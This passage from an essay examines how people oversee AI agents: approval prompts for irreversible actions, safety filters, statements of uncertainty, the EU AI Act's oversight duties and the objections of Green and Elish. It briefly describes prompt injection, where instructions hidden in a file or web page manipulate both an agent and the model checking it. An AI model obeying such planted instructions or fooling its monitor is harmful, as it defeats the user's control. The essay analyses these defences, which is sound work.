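If most actions are reversible, the agent can ask for approval only before the irreversible ones. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agent actions are irreversible, which would mean eight prompts for every 1,000 actions. This should reduce approval fatigue but would probably not be enough, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The prompts also have to be easier to understand.

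*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes an experimental system that asks for confirmation only when an action seems risky. In tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 per cent, but none of the 21 products in the paper's survey had adopted this approach by April 2026. Many products reduce prompts more crudely, with an "always allow" button. Each click widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products offered a way to narrow it.

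Browser security warnings offer a precedent. For years, many people ignored warnings that a site's connection might not be secure. The same paper credits researchers with fixing this through simpler wording, fewer warnings and safer defaults. But in one of those researchers' own reports, *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues wrote that they had failed to make the warning well understood, although nearly 30 per cent more users chose the safe option. They attributed the improvement to a design that steered people towards safety.

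An agent could do the same by making "move to trash" the large button and "delete permanently" the small one. This protects people who don't understand the choice, but only when the designer knows which option is safer. Designers usually know that for deleting files, but not for choosing between two ways to restructure a database.

### Statements of uncertainty

An agent can also tell the user how sure it is. Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence did not improve people's final answers in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. But in the experiment in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a language model. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect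 that could have been due to chance.

Doubt was useful to the participants in that study because they could look up the answer elsewhere. An agent's doubts should likewise be useful when the user can act on them. "I may have missed some refunds" gives the user something specific to test, but "this code may contain errors" applies to every program, so users soon ignore it. Stating uncertainty also can't help when the agent has correctly predicted what its action will do. The folder user's agent, for example, could have been certain that its command would delete the files.

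### Whether AI should take over the checking

All these designs still rely on a busy user who may misunderstand what she sees. Many researchers would prefer to have a second AI model check each action against the user's request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, published in May 2026, argues that no automated check can yet replace the user's confirmation and gives five reasons.

Requests are often too vague to determine whether an action is authorised. If a user tells her agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, she has arguably authorised whatever an attacker wrote there. Even a perfect model could not fill some gaps, because only the user knows the missing fact. The same attack, such as a hidden message in a web page, can also manipulate both a model and the model that checks it. A direct rule such as "read only the files in this project" requires no inference, and ordinary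 software can enforce it. The industry has chosen to rely on users. Of the 21 products, 15 used approval prompts, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach and 14 let them write rules. None relied on a model to infer what the user intended and block everything else.

The first argument against this position is that people do the same job badly. Suppose Anthropic's filter, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, checks 1,000 dangerous commands and a person then reviews whatever it lets through. The filter would block 890 and miss 110. If the person refused 13.6 per cent of those, as the testers did, she would stop about 15 more, for a total of 905. She would also have to review every harmless command to achieve that small gain.

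The other reasons are also weaker than they look. A rule about folders states precisely what the user wants, but a click on "approve" doesn't if she can't tell what the command does. The survey describes products as of April 2026, and Claude Code now uses Anthropic's filter by default. Attackers can fool models, but a command that looks routine can fool a person too.

The argument about missing facts still holds. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so the filter could detect them without private information. No filter could have determined that the folder user still needed one particular contract. The paper argues, in reply to optimists, that better models will not supply such facts, and this seems right. But the user can't supply them either if she doesn't realise that the decision depends on them.

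This suggests dividing the work according to what the model and the user each know. The model can work out what a command will do, and the user can say whether she objects to the result. She can correctly answer "Do you still need this contract?" without knowing anything about the command line. The paper favours a similar role for AI, in which models draft rules for users to edit and find ambiguities in a request before work begins. The drafts also need review, since one automated method the paper cites found only about 71 per cent of the necessary rules.

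Predicting the user's answer would be a poor substitute for asking. The paper cites a system that predicts whether users will approve an action with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know how often those users approved. In Claude Code, where people approve 97 per cent of requests, always predicting approval would be 97 per cent accurate. Even a perfect predictor would repeat the user's mistakes. It would have deleted the folder user's contract because it correctly predicted that she would approve the deletion.

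### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires some of these remedies. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Three further articles apply only to high-risk systems.

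The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to supply clear instructions for use. These must describe the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, its accuracy in tests, and any known circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could make it dangerous or less accurate. Automatically generated capability descriptions could provide some of this information. But the instructions go to the deployer, such as an employer, who must still pass them on to the person using the system.

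The overseer's own understanding is the subject of the Commission's text of *Article 14*. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

This list closely matches the steps of the loop, and the last item reflects the danger that an abrupt stop can pose. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A second person will catch many careless errors, but not a false belief that both people share.

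Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in the manual, but if the deployer gives one person 300 cases an hour to review, she will accept most of the system's suggestions anyway. An inspector can check that she attended a course, but not whether she stayed alert while working.

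### Which duties apply in December 2026

Only the duty on AI literacy applies so far, and in a weakened form. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Article | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI literacy | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Postponed |
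| 14 | Design for human oversight | Postponed |
| 26 | Competent overseers | Postponed |

The three postponed articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

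The original Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it. Lawmakers said they made the change because strict duties did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

The change makes it easier to comply without anyone learning much. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) points out that a record of completed training shows only that the training took place. It proposes more demanding standards for people with more responsibility. Someone who oversees a high-risk system would have to pass an assessment of her competence, and her employer would review it every year and whenever the system changed. These reviews would help when an update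 makes a user's knowledge out of date. But the best available tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public, so Interface recommends developing a sound workplace test before anyone issues certificates.

The lawmakers blamed the postponement partly on missing technical standards, which are meant to explain how companies can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not change those demands.

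The European Parliament and Council moved machinery, including industrial robots, out of the AI Act's main rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028. These must reflect a list of the Act's articles, including 13 and 14, but the list omits Article 26, which requires human overseers to have competence, authority and support. In factories, that requirement will have to come from other laws, such as those on workplace safety.

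Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not help the folder user even after 2028, because tidying files is not a high-risk use and a person who uses an agent privately is not a deployer. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, which suits a tool for screening job applicants better than an agent that can do many different tasks.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and found two problems. First, people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid asking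 whether it should use the algorithm at all.

Much of the evidence on agents supports the first point. People miss most silent defects, approve dangerous commands and trust plausible plans. But they can improve, as participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did after receiving feedback. Green's evidence also concerns government decisions, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend, where the overseer may never learn who was right. Someone checking a billing program, by contrast, can test it within minutes.

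A defender of the AI Act could answer the second point by noting that the Act also has separate rules on accuracy, data and risk management, and that Article 14, which requires human oversight, is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite those rules. As written, the Act doesn't let a provider excuse an inaccurate system by adding human oversight. Whether this holds in practice will depend on enforcement, which has not begun.

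Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He also wants the public to have a say before adoption. He does not propose leaving decisions to the algorithm alone. His proposal would fill a gap in Article 14, which requires designs that enable people to oversee a system but does not itself require proof that the oversight works. A provider could plant known errors in a trial and report how many the overseers caught. If they caught 39 per cent, as participants did with silent defects, a buyer would know not to rely on them as the main safeguard.

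### Elish's objection

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that what the person protects is the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

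Srivastava's flaw in P1 is the same problem from the maker's side. A company can use its operator as a crumple zone, shifting blame by saying the operator was badly trained. Legal duties could make this worse. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A provider could therefore protect itself by writing a long manual that warns of everything.

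The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly supports Elish's argument. The investigators faulted both Uber and the operator. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

Blame is sometimes shared. The investigators of the Asiana crash put some of it on Boeing and the airline, and the jury in the Key Largo case put some on Tesla. But it is fair to blame someone who understood the risk, had time to act and chose not to. Elish's argument applies to people who lacked the knowledge, time or authority to do better.

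To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know what the user saw. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A log that contains only "approved" makes the user look responsible, whatever she saw. If the log also records the prompt and how long it was on her screen, an investigator can see whether she ignored a plain warning that files would be lost or had two seconds to interpret a line of code.
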